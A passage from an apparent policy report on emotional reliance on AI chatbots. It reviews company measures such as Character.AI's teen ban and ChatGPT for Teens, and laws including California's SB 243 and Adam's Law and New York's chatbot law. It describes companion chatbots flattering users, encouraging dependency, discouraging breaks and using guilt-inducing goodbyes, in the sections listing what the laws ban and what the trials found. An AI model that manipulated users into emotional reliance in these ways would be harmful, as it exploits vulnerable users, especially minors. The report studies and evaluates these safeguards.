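These studies also can't confirm that a change exposes reliance people hadn't noticed, because none of them asked the same users beforehand how attached they were. A company that already plans to retire a model could test this by asking a random sample of users how they would cope without it, then switching them to the new model in random order over two months. Users still waiting to switch would serve as a comparison group. If those who had switched were sad for a week and then recovered, they were attached. If they were still sleeping badly or missing work a month later, and hadn't predicted it, they had been dependent without knowing it.

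## What have companies and lawmakers done to interrupt the shift?

Companies and US states have mostly acted to protect minors, by barring them from some kinds of chat, limiting how long they can chat, or banning replies that encourage an emotional bond. Adults get little more than reminders and referrals to crisis lines. Some experimental evidence supports banning replies that encourage a bond, but the case for reminders is mostly guesswork.

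Companies and lawmakers can target entry (who can start chatting), repeated use, disclosure (how the chatbot responds when someone confides in it) or exit (what happens when someone tries to stop). The table shows where their measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat | Under-18s | Entry | Since November 2025 |
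| Character.AI's reminder after an hour | All users | Repeated use | Older than the ban |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Under-18s | Repeated use, disclosure | Since August 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | All users, with extra duties for known minors | Repeated use, disclosure | Since January 2026 |
| California's Adam's Law | Under-18s | All four | Most duties start in July 2027 |
| New York's chatbot law | Under-18s | Repeated use, disclosure | Starts in January 2027 |
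| Italy's ban on Replika | Everyone in Italy | Entry | Since 2023 |

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit them to two hours of chat a day, then lower the limit as the deadline approached. The change affected about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

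The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This is a sensible worry, because a filter can block a sexual scene, but any filter would allow a kind conversation about a horrible day at school. Many people come to rely on a chatbot through conversations like that.

Teenagers can still use Character.ai's guided "Stories", in which they choose how the characters and plot develop, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. These may be a decent substitute for those who came for the fiction. Creative outlets helped nearly all the roleplayers who mentioned them in Shen and colleagues' Reddit study. Teenagers who miss a particular character's company will probably get less from Stories.

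To enforce the ban, Character.AI also has to know who is under 18. If its own tools can't tell, the company plans to use facial recognition and identity checks, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports questions about how well the age checks would work.

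Character.AI had tried gentler measures first. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes a reminder that all users received after an hour of chatting. The company also gave parents more information, filtered the characters available to teenagers and limited romantic conversations. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that it had lost much of its under-18 user base because of the teen protections. This loss doesn't show that reminders reduce use, because the company changed several things and teenagers annoyed by the filters may have moved to an app without them.

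### What OpenAI and Replika have changed

OpenAI still lets teenagers use ChatGPT but gives them a different version. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves users to this version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The teen version has extra parental controls and features to promote healthy use. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, the model's instructions include encouraging teenagers to seek real-world support. For adults, they tell the model to balance safety and helpfulness with the user's autonomy. Because OpenAI assigns the versions by age, Daniel, the nurse, would get the adult version by default, however much he relied on ChatGPT.

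In 2025 OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions and made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for new models. These tests score the model's replies, so they can show that a new model is less likely to encourage reliance, but not that people rely on it less.

The best-documented changes to Replika are still those that followed Italy's 2023 order. Luka tightened age checks and removed erotic roleplay, though it later restored the feature for existing users. Italy's ban on the app keeps people from starting to use it. The €5 million fine that Boles reports gives Luka a reason to protect data more carefully, but not necessarily to make its companion less clingy.

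### What SB 243 requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), companies have four main duties:

- They must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise.
- They must have a procedure for messages about suicide or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service.
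- If they know that a user is a minor, they must say that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours of continuous use, and take steps against sexually explicit content.
- From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

None of this directly addresses emotional reliance. An earlier draft came closer. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging them to chat more. It would also have required reminders for all users, not only minors. Legislators dropped these provisions, which were the most likely to affect repeated use by adults.

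The law covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. ChatGPT comforts Ana as well as drafting her emails, so it would be hard to argue that productivity is its only use.

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) also concludes that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because it concerns what a chatbot can do, whatever its maker designed it for. *California becomes first state to regulate AI companion chatbots* (Bellan, 2025) lists Meta and OpenAI among the companies covered. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (Future of Privacy Forum) is less certain, partly because people could disagree about when repeated conversations count as "sustained".

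### Adam's Law and New York's ban

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, a much stricter law for minors known as Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The bill passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. OpenAI also supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

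From July 2027, a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. The enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), limits minors by default to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. It also turns off push notifications and memory of past conversations, though a company can keep memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds if it adds safeguards. Only a parent can change these defaults.

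Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- expressing romantic interest in a minor, or claiming to have emotions
- claiming to understand the minor because of a special relationship
- encouraging reliance on it for emotional support
- flattering the minor excessively
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often
- presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

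The evidence for these bans is stronger than for anything else in the law. In the British trial, relationship-seeking behaviour increased separation distress. The trial couldn't separate the effects of warmth and flattery, but that distinction isn't needed to support a law that restricts both. The participants were adults, so teenagers' reactions might be stronger or weaker.

A limit of two hours a day will stop someone from chatting through the night, but it still leaves plenty of time to become attached. It allows 14 hours a week, more than four times the weekly minimum that Manoli and colleagues set for their study of heavy users.

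The ban on encouraging reliance will also fail to prevent some of it. A chatbot helping a 15-year-old apologize to a friend might add that the quarrel must have been upsetting. That comment, like the one at the start of Ana's story, offers comfort without clearly encouraging reliance.

Adam's Law also seems to leave a gap between the old rules and the new ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder. The text gives no later date for the deletion, but the new limits don't begin until July 2027.

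The law requires independent audits by 2029, but until 2032 it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption probably covers most makers of specialist companion apps, leaving the makers of the big assistants to be audited. The auditors will check whether a company followed its safety rules, not whether its users became less reliant.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on 28 October 2026 that bans 12 categories of chatbot behaviour towards minors, including pretending to be human and building emotional dependency. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

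In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes a policy analyst who thinks it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. For example, a chatbot that asks a boy on Friday how Thursday's exam went could be seen as attentive or as building dependency. California's list is more specific, so companies should find it easier to follow.

Twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026. LaCasse describes them as acting in place of the federal government. According to Eichen and Leong, Colorado's law applies age estimation to every publicly available conversational AI service, which avoids the argument about what counts as a companion.

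### Do reminders and referrals reduce reliance?

The British, ChatGPT and Replika trials didn't test break reminders, so the evidence is indirect, and most of it isn't encouraging. Telling people that a chatbot is an AI probably does little to prevent attachment, because most attached users already know this, as Xie and Pentina's interviewees did.

A reminder after three hours also comes too late for many people. If Daniel chats for 40 minutes every evening, he will never see one, even if he can't face a bad shift without the chatbot. In the British trial, warmth had an effect even in chats of ten minutes or less. China's two-hour reminder has the same weakness, although its rules also call for a reminder when someone seems to rely on the chatbot too much.

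Even a well-timed reminder may not change what people do. The users Vecchione and colleagues followed rarely stopped after noticing that their practical chats had become emotional. But they noticed late, and an earlier warning might work better.

Referring people to other people has slightly more support. In the experiment on difficult conversations, participants who rehearsed with an AI were more likely to have the real conversation afterwards. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) asked 17 young American adults with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression to design chatbots that would help with such conversations. The participants wanted help deciding what to say, and something they could show the other person to explain what they were going through. One had told an AI how someone usually reacted, so that it could suggest careful wording and a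 way to end the conversation if it went badly.

The study also identified a risk that such chatbots would leave the user to do all the work of keeping a relationship going, and would discourage give and take. It collected ideas but didn't test whether anyone came to rely less on a chatbot.

Character.AI could test its reminder fairly cheaply by showing it after 20 minutes instead of an hour to a random half of its adult users. It could then compare how much each group chatted over the next three months and how many people in each had tried and failed to cut down. The number who failed to cut down matters more, since a reminder could shorten casual users' chats without helping anyone who has lost control.

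### Four proposals from Shi and colleagues

Shi and colleagues think laws like SB 243 focus too much on companion apps and on harm within a single conversation. They want the law to clearly cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and to address gradual changes in whom people turn to for support.

**Chatbots could tell users when a task has become emotional.** New users would learn at sign-up that chatting may change where they look for support, and the chatbot would later notify them when a conversation moved from practical help to emotional support. This acts on disclosure, at the point where Ana started to write about dreading Mondays. But false alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 conversations are emotional, in line with the 3% that Shi and colleagues cite, and software detects 27 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 970. It would send about 49 mistaken notices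 and 27 correct ones, and people might soon learn to ignore them.

One proposal is to limit memory in emotional conversations. Shi and colleagues argue that memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment. The British trial gives this little support, since memory had no detectable effect on most measures over a month. Memory might matter more after a year, but no trial has tested that yet. For someone who already has a companion, losing its memory could feel like losing the companion, so it would be kinder to apply a limit only to new users.

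One proposal is for companies to stop rewarding their systems for time spent, messages sent or return visits in conversations that offer emotional support. This targets repeated use and makes sense, because a company that profits from longer chats has little reason to help people end them. But models could still learn to please users, because developers also train them on people's ratings of individual replies. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether companies complied.

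Independent audits of long-term effects would examine whether heavy emotional use goes along with more loneliness and less contact between people. Such audits would be useful, but a correlation wouldn't show which came first. Auditors could learn much more if companies introduced changes to random groups of users and let the auditors compare the results.

Shi and colleagues also want chatbots to occasionally suggest that users share their worries with a friend, relative or professional. This could help users who have someone to confide in but have stopped thinking of them, though it might only hurt those who have no one.

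### The case against restriction

Some people say that chatbots have helped them through very bad periods, and a few of the teenagers in Namvarpour and colleagues' study used theirs to practise talking to people. Common Sense Media, which opposes companions for under-18s, accepts that Character.AI may help with loneliness but considers the claim unproven. The randomised trials found little average benefit or harm to wellbeing, so they are weak evidence for keeping adults away from chatbots.

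Adults can reasonably object to losing something they enjoy because other people can't control their use of it. Going by the British trial, if every company replaced a warm chatbot with a cold one, roughly one user in 23 would avoid coming to want it more while liking it less, and the other 22 would probably find theirs less engaging. A ban on guilt-inducing goodbyes would take much less away from adults, because they could still have all the affection they wanted until they decided to leave.

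Age checks also affect adults, who may end up with the version for minors if they don't want to prove their age. New York tries to limit the intrusion by requiring companies to offer at least one method that doesn't involve government identification and to delete the age data afterwards.

Cutting people off from a companion chatbot can harm them. Character.AI gave its teenage users 27 days' notice before they lost characters that some of them may have talked to every night. The grief that followed Replika's 2023 update suggests that some would be distressed, and those who had kept the chatbot secret would have nobody to talk to about losing it. Neither of California's laws requires companies to give notice before withdrawing a companion, but China's rules require it where possible.

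This is a stronger argument against sudden withdrawal than against age limits. A company could close open-ended chat to new teenage users immediately but give existing ones several months to stop, let them keep their chat histories, and offer them a person to contact if they were struggling. The delay would expose some of them for longer, including any the chatbot was already harming, so it would need exceptions.
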